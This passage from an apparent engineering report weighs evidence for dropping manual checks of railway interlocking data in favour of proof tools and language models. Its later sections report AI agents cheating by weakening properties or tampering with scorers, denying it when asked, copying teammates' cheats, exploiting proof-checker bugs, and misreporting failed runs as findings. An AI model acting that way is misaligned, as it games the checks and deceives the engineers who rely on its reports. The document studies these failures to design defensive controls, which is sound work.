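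A good tool can easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of errors has a 22% chance of finding all 299, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. A supplier that expects the occasional miss should plan a larger trial from the start.

The errors also have to differ. A proof tool that correctly handles one way of writing data will probably do so every time, so 299 copies of the same mistake are little better evidence than one. A result for all errors together may also be weak evidence about the check the supplier wants to drop. If only 20 of the 299 errors concern the locking of points, finding all 20 shows only that the miss rate for that kind of error is below about 14%.

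Published trials are often smaller than this. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 language models 114 faulty chip designs to review, along with correct versions. One model missed none of the 114, which shows a miss rate below about 2.6%, but not below 1%.

### Planted errors

The quickest way to collect enough errors is to plant them in correct data, which engineers call seeding. The team then knows how many errors there are and can include dangerous kinds that designers rarely make. SafeCap's developers planted twelve errors in their 2019 trials.

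Researchers disagree about how well planted errors stand in for real ones. Much of the evidence concerns mutants, which are programs that software has altered in one small way, for example by changing "and" to "or". *FlyCatcher* (2026) cites a strong correlation between how well a method detects mutants and how well it detects real errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as a valid substitute in many settings, but warns that they may include too many simple slips and too few mistakes in algorithms or data structures.

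Mahmud compared real errors with mutants on 42 chip designs, using one of each per design. Across all 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). A trial that used only mutants would therefore have understated the miss rate for real errors by a factor of about three. The real errors came from chip code written by language models, so they may differ from human mistakes.

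The gap could be smaller for a proof tool, which finds subtle errors as easily as obvious ones. At Milton Keynes, a designer misunderstood a change at a neighbouring interlocking, and the data lacked a condition as a result. Deleting a condition at random could produce the same error. For a proof tool, the greater danger is that the people who plant errors will break rules they know about, which are the rules most likely to be covered by properties.

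The way a team plants errors can also affect how many gaps it finds in its tests. *BugGen* (2025) describes software that uses language models to plant realistic errors in chip designs. In five designs from the OpenTitan project, the existing tests missed about 10% of the planted errors. On another set of modules, BugGen produced 36 errors that the tests did not detect, while an existing tool called Certitude produced two.

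Someone also has to examine each apparent miss, because a supposed error may be harmless. In Mahmud's original set of 120 designs, six of the "faulty" ones behaved the same as the correct versions and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

### Old designs and parallel running

A supplier can avoid the question of realism by running the tool on old designs with known errors. In Britain, for example, it could use the faulty data that entered service at Milton Keynes and the other stations in RAIB's review. These errors are especially useful because people missed them, so they help show whether the tool misses the same things as manual checks.

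Old records contain only the errors that somebody found. The supplier also needs each design as it was before the checkers corrected it, and may not have kept those drafts. If the developers used the same designs to refine their properties, the tool will do better on those designs than on new ones, so they should keep some designs out of development.

This kind of trial should count all known errors, not only those the tool was built to find. *FlyCatcher* cites a study that found that static bug detectors, a widely used class of tools, typically find only 1–3% of the bugs in a system.

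In parallel running, the tool and the checkers examine the same new designs separately, and the supplier compares their findings. This tests the tool on the mistakes that the supplier's designers make now. But it is slow. If each station's data contained ten errors within the tool's scope, the supplier would need 30 stations to collect 299. Errors that both the tool and the checkers miss also stay hidden unless they come to light in service.

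Using all three methods would be sensible, with planted errors for rare and dangerous mistakes, old designs for errors that people are known to have missed, and parallel running for current work. None of them fully shows how people will behave once the supplier has dropped the check. The best evidence of that comes from projects that have dropped one.

### Intel's Core i7

Kaivola and colleagues replaced most testing of the Core i7 processor's execution cluster with formal verification. The cluster carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 different low-level instructions. They started with separate teams for testing and proof, and decided during the design work to wind down the testing.

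Engineers still simulated the cluster extensively to check its basic functions, and they did a moderate amount of testing with difficult cases. They entirely dropped coverage-driven testing, normally the main stage, which uses random inputs to reach coverage goals. Intel kept its simulations of the whole chip and its tests of the first manufactured chips.

Before the Core i7, Intel had formally verified floating-point circuits since the Pentium Pro, worked at the level of the whole cluster on the Pentium 4, and begun to reduce testing on the Core 2. On the Core i7, five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. Teams that test a cluster are typically about the same size or slightly smaller, so replacing tests with proofs did not save labour on this project. Kaivola and colleagues found the work considerably easier to repeat on later projects.

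The team reports five errors that the verification missed:

| Error | Why the verification missed it | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster signalled an event wrongly when it passed negative infinity directly to a floating-point store | The specification did not say what should happen | After the first chips were made |
| When two threads received a mode setting at the same moment, both could end up with the same value | Engineers had not yet verified this logic | After the first chips were made |
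| Some memory accesses reported the wrong type of fault | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong | After the first chips were made |
| Some calculations wrongly raised a flag for lost precision | The design and the specification had both missed the same intended change from an earlier project | In full-chip simulation |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the result of the next comparison | Engineers had not yet verified this logic | In full-chip simulation |

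Three of the five errors that escaped came from wrong specifications and two from unfinished work. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that no error escaped because of a failure in their method. That conclusion is too generous for a safety case, because writing the specification is part of the method, and a supplier that drops tests depends on the specification.

The remaining tests made up for some of these weaknesses. Full-chip simulation compares the processor with a separate model of how it should behave, so it could catch the wrong precision flag. A better prover would have missed that error because the design matched its formal specification. The team also checked every assumption about the rest of the chip during full-chip simulation, which exposed many that were wrong or too restrictive.

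Tests on manufactured chips cover far more than simulation can. The full-chip simulation ran at two or three cycles per second and the real processor at 2.66 billion, so all the simulation before manufacture equalled a few minutes of running one chip. Intel usually spends another 9 to 12 months on development after making the first chips, and it corrected the three escaped errors before the processor reached production quality. A signalling supplier has no comparable stage for finding such errors before trains depend on the interlocking.

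The two errors from unfinished work suggest keeping each test until the proof that replaces it is complete. Intel did this in some areas by using simulation as a temporary back-up. Kaivola and colleagues think an automatic comparison with the model used in simulation would probably have revealed at least two of the three wrong specifications.

The verified cluster had three escaped errors, the fewest of any cluster in the design. This is good evidence that proof can replace a large and important part of testing, but it is not a controlled comparison. The clusters do different jobs, and Intel chose the one it had been verifying for years, whose well-documented calculations suited proof. A comparison with the same cluster in earlier processors would be more informative.

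### The Paris metro

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has used formal proof on railway software since the late 1980s. David Bonvoisin, the head of its reliability and safety division, gives the company's account in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016). RATP began with SACEM, the train control system on line A of the regional network. After SACEM had passed its validation tests, trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then worked through proofs of the software by hand and found safety errors that the test campaigns had missed. According to Bonvoisin, nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in the 26 years since. This supports using proof as well as tests, because the track trials first showed that something was wrong.

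For line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and turn it into code in small steps, proving each one. In *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (2000), Boulanger and Gallardo report that the work involved about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proofs, all of which Matra completed. Matra dropped its unit and integration tests and kept its function tests. Bonvoisin reports that, as of 2016, the software had needed no modification in 18 years of service.

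RATP's policy was to validate safety software again by different methods, and its team ran more than 5,000 tests of its own as well as relying on the proofs. While Matra was still developing and validating the software, this second validation produced 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the software, across three versions of three applications. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many of the anomalies were in code that Matra had already proved. The software also ran on the Vital Coded Processor, which uses coded data to detect errors in the computer's operation (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999, *Météor*).

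Line 14 is therefore a case of partial replacement, since the supplier dropped its lower-level tests but the client kept its independent ones. The long record in service is encouraging, but it was achieved with the client's tests in place, so a supplier could not use it to justify dropping those tests as well.

RATP later developed a method called PERF, which proves properties of finished software, so suppliers do not have to change how they write it. RATP used PERF for its own safety assessments of train control software on lines 5 and 13, separately from the suppliers' validation. Bonvoisin writes that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had not found, in time to fix them before the systems entered service. This is strong evidence for adding proof to tests, but weaker evidence for dropping tests, because it does not show what PERF missed.

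RATP also found that using this kind of proof instead of validation tests cut total validation work by roughly 25%. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional validation, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. The savings come later, when they check changes to the same software.

RATP is reporting on itself, and Bonvoisin doesn't give the number of bugs for each project or break down the 25%. RATP had paid to develop some of the tools and was promoting the approach to its suppliers, but it was cautious in practice. When it introduced a new type of relay interlocking at the end of 2016, it planned to use traditional verification for the first installation and wait until 2019 to rely on the new proof-based process.

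### What proof costs compared with testing

The most detailed comparison of effort comes from SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to take off or land. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports about 330 faults over a project of 19 person-years. The engineers proved properties of the specification, written in the mathematical notation Z, and later of the code. An earlier paper on the project by King and colleagues gives each phase's share of the faults and of the effort. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

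| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults found relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |

Proof of the specification had an advantage because it came first, when there were more faults to find. A fairer comparison is with another team that was writing test cases from the same specification at the same time, with a similar amount of effort. That team found four faults in the specification, while the people doing the proofs found 50.

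Part of that benefit came from the engineers, who constructed these proofs largely by hand. King and colleagues classified 32 of the faults found during one common type of proof. The engineers found ten of these because they had to study the specification closely, not because the proof failed. A tool that proves everything automatically might find fewer faults of this kind.

The comparison between code proof and unit tests matters more to a supplier that wants to drop tests. Code proof found more faults for the effort, even though engineers had already done much of the unit testing. King and colleagues checked a few of the faults found by unit tests and confirmed that code proof would also have found them. The exceptions were faults in two small but critical calculations, where the proof system could not account for rounding errors. A project without unit tests would have needed another way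 to find those faults, such as the manual numerical analysis the engineers used to confirm the calculations.

King and colleagues warn that a single project with so few faults cannot be conclusive, and that they had not analysed how serious the faults were. The project also kept all its types of testing, so it measured what proof added, not the effect of dropping tests.

SHOLIS is also old. In a 2016 discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin pointed out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that formal methods had progressed since SHOLIS, and mentioned a later project, iFACTS. Chapman, who had worked on SHOLIS, replied in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32* that he had started coding and proving it in late 1995, on a single-core workstation that he recalled the whole company sharing. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, so code proof would probably take less effort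 today.

More recently, Li and colleagues checked an Intel block by formal verification alone. They found and fixed all 32 known errors in over 30% less time than two other blocks took with simulation, and reached their coverage goals in about half the time. The three blocks had almost the same number of requirements, but the formally verified one had about 4,000 lines of code, compared with 6,000 and 16,000 for the others, so some of the saving may have come from its smaller size.

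These figures fit with RATP's 25% and Airbus's hope of halving the cost of design and unit verification, but each organisation counted different work. *please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual estimates of the human effort that proof takes as "unprincipled anecdotes". A supplier should expect little or no saving on its first project, and should measure its own costs before it promises savings.

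### A randomised trial in breast screening

None of these engineering projects assigned designs at random to the old and new methods. Medical researchers have run a randomized trial of a similar change. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace the second reader for most women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

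*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. These include the cancers that screening missed, so they are similar to errors found after a railway enters service.

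The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, meaning that the rate of interval cancers could be at most 20% higher with AI than without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is just inside the limit.

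Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial supports the claim that the new arrangement was not much worse. Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

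MASAI measured people and software working together. Radiologists may still have trusted the software too much in some cases, as readers did in the earlier mammography experiment, but any harm this caused did not outweigh the benefits. The result does not support removing the radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. Sánchez also points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or diagnoses of cancers that would never have caused harm.

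The software can change before a trial like this ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. It enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same kind of task. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. This apparent improvement also changes which women would get a second reader, and MASAI did not test that arrangement.

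*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which used a quicker method similar to parallel running. Researchers compared different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the trial's limit.

Older software had less success. In the British CADET II trial, one reader with computer-aided detection found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*. But the single reader called back 3.9% of women for further tests, compared with 3.4% for two readers. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that the extra assessments, equipment and training cost more than the reading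 time saved. A signalling supplier could also lose its savings if its engineers spent the saved hours dealing with false alarms.

Signalling could not copy MASAI directly, because the trial needed about 106,000 women to produce 175 interval cancers, and errors found in working interlockings are far too rare to count this way. A client could instead assign stations at random to full or reduced checking, then have an independent team check all of them fully before they open. The outcome would be the number of errors that team found. This would cost more than either method alone and would miss any error that the independent team also missed, but no station would open with fewer checks than before.

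### Projects that nobody writes about

Almost all the engineering evidence comes from organisations describing their own successes. Intel's verification team wrote about the Core i7, RATP about PERF and Airbus about unit proof. A company that dropped its tests and then found serious errors in service would have little reason to publish that, and its lawyers might forbid it. A team that tried to replace its tests and then went back to them may never have written about it.

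Selective publication can make dropping tests look safer than it is. Suppose that 20 projects drop a set of tests and five of them go badly. If ten of the successful projects publish their results and only one of the others does, readers will see a failure rate of 9% (one in 11) when the true rate is 25%.

The published cases show that partial replacement can work, but not how often it does. They also shared favourable conditions. Intel and RATP had years of experience with proof before they relied on it heavily, and both kept independent tests of the finished product. A supplier new to formal verification should not expect the same results.

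Medicine has reduced this problem by registering trials before they report, as the MASAI researchers did. Registration makes it harder to drop a disappointing result quietly. Unfavourable results do get published. *MAVARIC*, a British trial of automated help with reading cervical smears, estimated that going back to fully manual reading would find more cases of serious cell changes, at a cost of £2,500 for each additional case. The screening programme's managers could then decide whether finding those cases was worth the money.

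A signalling client could similarly have the supplier file its trial plan with the assessor before the trial begins. The plan would state the version of the tool and the properties, the number and source of the errors, and the number of misses that would count as failure. The supplier would then have to report the result, whatever it was, and any trial it stopped early.

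## Language models as checkers and as writers of proofs

A language model can help verify a station's points data in two ways. It can write a proof that the points never move under a train, which a small program then checks, or it can read the data and report whether it found anything wrong. The checker should reject a faulty proof, but a report that misses an error in the data looks the same as a correct one. A supplier therefore needs different evidence for the two uses, even if the same model does both.

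### Proofs that a model writes

The Siemens and Swansea verifier leaves 35–40% of properties undecided, and some need only an extra invariant. A language model could suggest thousands of invariants. A wrong suggestion would waste computing time, but the checker would reject any proof that relied on it, and a person would then check the property by hand. The model's mistakes lead to unfinished proofs rather than missed errors, so the supplier does not have to qualify the model and can switch to a newer one.

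The supplier still needs evidence that the formal statement of the property, the translation of the site data and the checker are correct. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every proof. Mathematicians then had to work out what the accepted proofs established.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. A mistake that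 makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole result. A signalling manager could misread "all properties proved" in the same way.

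#### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

One of OpenAI's proofs established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Five outside experts reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

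In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

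An assessor could do the same for an interlocking. Before looking at the supplier's formal properties, an independent signalling engineer could write a few statements that must follow from correct properties, such as "the points stay still if only section 1 is clear". If a tool cannot derive one of these from the proved properties, either the properties are too weak or the engineer has misunderstood the rule.

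#### Why a successful proof says little about the property

Mathematicians sometimes have better evidence that a statement is right. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the exceptional groups. The post argues that the strongest evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because a mistake in such an exact list would probably make the theorem false.

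Safety properties lack this protection. A property that checks one track section instead of two is easier to prove than the correct one, so a successful proof gives almost no evidence that engineers wrote the right property. People need to check premise 2, that the properties express the requirements, as carefully when a language model writes the proofs as when an ordinary prover does.

#### Translation by a model

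Models can also translate written requirements and arguments into formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish an easier task from a harder one. In the easier task, people have already translated the theorem correctly, and the model only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the harder task, the model has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, without changing the meaning. A model can appear to succeed at the harder task by replacing a claim with a different one that it can prove.

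Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that in every case, so a supplier cannot expect a translator that is always faithful. An engineer can still settle what a particular signalling clause means, and the restricted English that SafeCap's developers use removes some of the ambiguity before anyone writes a formula.

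One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal theorem, but someone who read the written proof to learn why the result holds would be studying a different argument. Similarly, if a model proves a property of the points and adds an explanation in plain English, an assessor should not accept the explanation as evidence unless someone has matched it to the formal proof. This check is especially important if the explanation lists the assumptions.

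### Checkers facing a more capable prover

A proof checker that has worked well for years may be less dependable once AI systems start searching for proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

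de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part but failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the false proof was built to exploit both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported theirs. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

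Multiplying the failure rates of two checkers would have been badly misleading here. That calculation assumes the checkers fail independently, but a prover that searches for anything both accept may find a case where both fail. A supplier that relies on two checkers should keep both up to date and find out whether they share any code or design.

The danger from agents acting on their own seems small so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked. However, AI has revealed a short series of bugs in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants.

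AI also helped to fix the problem. Under Breitner's close supervision, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The project began during Breitner's leave from work, which started in July, and con-leche shipped with Lean by mid-October. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November, mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

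The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not bugs in the compiler or in the supporting software that runs it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the new version follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to be in Rust's compiler too, so running both versions gives strong protection.

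Mebsout and Tinelli judged that fully verifying most modern model checkers would take enormous effort. Con-leche suggests that AI has made full verification much easier for proof checkers, which are far simpler than model checkers. A railway supplier could reasonably ask for a verified checker now, but would still need separate evidence that the translated model matches the site data.

An assessor must also be able to rerun the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the Xena post reports that a first attempt to compile it ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. A supplier that submits proofs this large should make sure the assessor has a suitable machine, preferably one the supplier does not control.

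### When an agent can change the property

An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, might also get a proof accepted by changing what it has to prove. Suppose an agent has to prove that the program moves a set of points only when sections 1 and 2 are both clear, but the site data wrongly tests only section 1, so no valid proof exists. If the agent can edit every file, it could delete section 2 from the property, add an assumption that section 2 is clear whenever section 1 is, or change the definition of "clear". The checker would accept the proof after any of these changes.

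These edits would be hard to spot because engineers make similar ones for good reasons. For example, SafeCap's developers narrow properties and add supporting statements to remove false alarms.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. He reports that the cheating included tampering with the scorer, which is similar to weakening the property to be proved.

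Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, would be too high if nothing else protected the property. At that rate, an agent would cheat on 20 of 2,500 undecided properties. The tests did not involve writing proofs, so the rate for proofs could be much higher or lower.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

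The supplier can prevent this kind of cheating by controlling which files the agent can change. Engineers should approve the property, the definitions and the translated model, then store them where the agent can read but not change them. Before accepting a proof, a separate program should compare the checksums of these files with those of the approved versions. It should also list every assumption the proof uses, and reject the proof if engineers have not approved them all. In Lean, these assumptions include extra axioms and the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof. If the agent concludes that a property is wrong, it can report this to an engineer, who decides.

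The supplier should test these controls too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable opportunities to cheat in computing tasks, because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss cheating. A supplier could similarly give an agent a station with a known error and leave an editable copy of the property within its reach. The proof should fail. If the system reports success, the supplier has found a gap in its controls, however often the agent usually cheats.

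### Models that read a design and give a verdict

A reviewing model might report that line 212 of the site data tests only one of two track sections, and an engineer can confirm this in a few minutes. If the model also reports that it found nothing else wrong, the engineer cannot confirm that without repeating the review. Similarly, a model can suggest a hazard missing from a hazard log, an ambiguous requirement or a defeater in a safety case, and people can judge each suggestion, but the model cannot show that it has found them all.

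Reviewing models are useful as advisers, but a supplier that drops a manual check has to rely on the model's report that there are no errors beyond those it flagged. That report has no soundness guarantee, so the evidence for it has to be statistical.

#### Miss rates

The supplier first needs to measure how often the model misses errors like those the supplier's own designers make. Under the rule from the previous section, the model must catch all of 299 representative errors to show a miss rate below 1%. The test must also include correct designs, to measure false alarms.

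A trial of a language model needs more varied errors than a trial of a proof tool, because a language model behaves less consistently. It might detect a missing condition in a short file and miss the same mistake in a long one. Text that has no effect on a prover may also influence it, such as a comment saying that a senior engineer has approved the next 40 lines. The trial should therefore repeat each kind of error in files of different lengths and styles, some with misleading comments.

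#### Repeated runs and wording

A model can also give different answers when it reads the same file twice, and an average miss rate doesn't show whether it misses the same errors each time. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors on average. The first always finds half of the errors and has an 80% chance of finding each of the others. If its runs are independent, running it twice cuts the share missed to 2%. The other model always finds the same 90% and never finds the rest, so running it again adds nothing. To tell these cases apart, the supplier has to run the model several times on each error. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of its cheating tests five times.

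Extra runs do not replace extra errors. Five runs on each of 60 errors give 300 results, but they still cover only 60 errors.

The instructions given to the model are also part of the tool. The supplier should test several wordings that an engineer would consider equivalent, for example with and without a statement that designers have already checked the data. If the miss rate changes much between them, the supplier should fix the exact wording and treat the measured rate with caution, because the model may be just as sensitive to the wording of the data.

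#### New versions

Results for one model are weak evidence about the next. In Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days apart, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. These are cheating rates rather than miss rates, but they show how much behaviour can differ within one family of models.

A supplier should therefore record the exact version it tested and repeat the full trial before using another. If the provider withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, people have to resume the manual check until it does. Repeating the trial takes fairly little work once the supplier has a good set of errors, since 299 errors with five runs each need 1,495 reviews. The supplier must keep those errors private, as Gray Swan does with its test items, or the answers may end up in the training data of later models.

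The work under review can change too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens freelance work and decides whether a client would accept it. The Center calibrated the judge on earlier models' work but concluded that human judges are still necessary. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A trial on honest mistakes would not show whether a reviewer could detect such a substitution.

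Models can also misread evidence they produced themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, the best met 65% of the criteria for human employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model running a supplier's verification tools could mistake a file that failed to load for a design without errors. Someone should check the set-up and the raw results before relying on the model's summary.

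### AI checking AI-written work

If the same model writes and reviews the site data, both steps may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, a local rule might require a delay after a train stops before the overlap beyond a signal is released. If the model instead treats the overlap as releasable as soon as the train stops, it will leave out the delay when writing the data and miss the omission when reviewing it. Errors that are hard for the writer to avoid are also hard for the reviewer to find, so multiplying the two error rates would underestimate the chance of an undetected error.

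Models may also rate their own work too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were not necessarily less biased towards their own work and could be more biased. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will solve the problem.

This kind of bias is only indirect evidence about missed safety errors. Mahmud's results on chip designs are more direct, because language models had written the code that contained the real errors. The reviewing models missed those errors about three times as often as they missed errors introduced by automatically altering code. Blind spots shared by the writing and reviewing models could explain the difference, but the altered code may also have been easier to judge.

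A reviewing model from another developer should help, but models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from the same public documents. The supplier should measure this overlap by collecting errors that the writing model makes in practice and counting how many the reviewing model finds. Errors planted by people would not show whether the two models share mistakes.

Agents working in groups can also copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

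A reviewer can correctly reject a weakened property and still leave an example for other agents to follow. Deleting the rejected attempt may not be enough for agents that have already seen it. In Vaid's experiments, when agents moved on to a different problem and a blank record, 70% of those previously exposed to an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been blank. Vaid exposed agents to cheats deliberately, so these figures do not measure how often this would happen in a signalling project. A supplier should restart with new agents that have no access to the rejected work.

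### How the existing tool rules would apply

Under DO-178C, the aviation standard, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required process and its output is not verified. A model would therefore need qualification if its clean report replaced a human review, but not if it wrote proofs that a trustworthy checker then verified.

If the developer claimed credit only for that review, the lowest level, TQL-5, would apply, and the evidence would come mainly from the user's own tests. A few successful tests are weak evidence for a language model, because its answer may change with the next file or run. If the developer also used the clean report to cut other work on the most critical software, TQL-4 would apply. That level also requires a full description of the tool's functions, which would be extremely hard to write for a general-purpose model.

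For railways, the draft amendment on AI leaves the technical requirements of EN 50716 unchanged, so a supplier that uses a model as a reviewer would still have to say how the model's output could be wrong and how those failures will be handled. The supplier could list the kinds of error the model misses most often and have a person or a proof tool check for each.

### When human review cannot keep pace

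There is a serious argument for relying on models before all this evidence exists, because AI can now produce work faster than people can read it. At 1,000 lines each working day, one person would need about 50 years to read the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof. The Yang–Mills committee has received several other submissions, and Douglas and colleagues say they cannot promise to review each one. If people have no time to review a design properly, they may just skim it and sign it off, and a model with a known 5% miss rate could be much safer. Waiting also prolongs the risk when the unreviewed change would correct a dangerous fault already in service.

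For proofs, this argument is largely right. If a sound checker accepts the 13 million lines, nobody needs to read them, and people can concentrate on the statement. The statement of Axiom's theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but the definitions that matter take up only about 5,600 of them, or 2%. Checking those is still a lot of work, but a small team can do it. A supplier could therefore immediately stop reading proofs and move its reviewers to properties, definitions and assumptions.

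The argument is weaker for verdicts, because a shortage of reviewers does not make a model less likely to miss an error. If people have no time to check something, the supplier can add a model at once and should benefit from it. But its safety case should then state that no effective human review takes place, rather than claim credit for both the model and human review. The supplier also decides how much AI-written data it puts into service, and a station's owner can postpone its opening if the review is unfinished.

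Epoch has taken a more gradual approach. Hong and colleagues report that it now partly automates one basic task, making simple charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. People still do the work that needs more judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch later tested six models, including newer ones, and none met its standard for employees. A signalling supplier could also start with a narrow check, but it should use a language model only where nobody can write the rule down precisely. An ordinary program could more reliably check, for example, whether every signal name in the data appears on the track plan. Representative errors are hardest to collect for checks without a precise rule, so these will probably be the last manual checks that a supplier can safely drop.

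## Who has to accept the change, and under which rules

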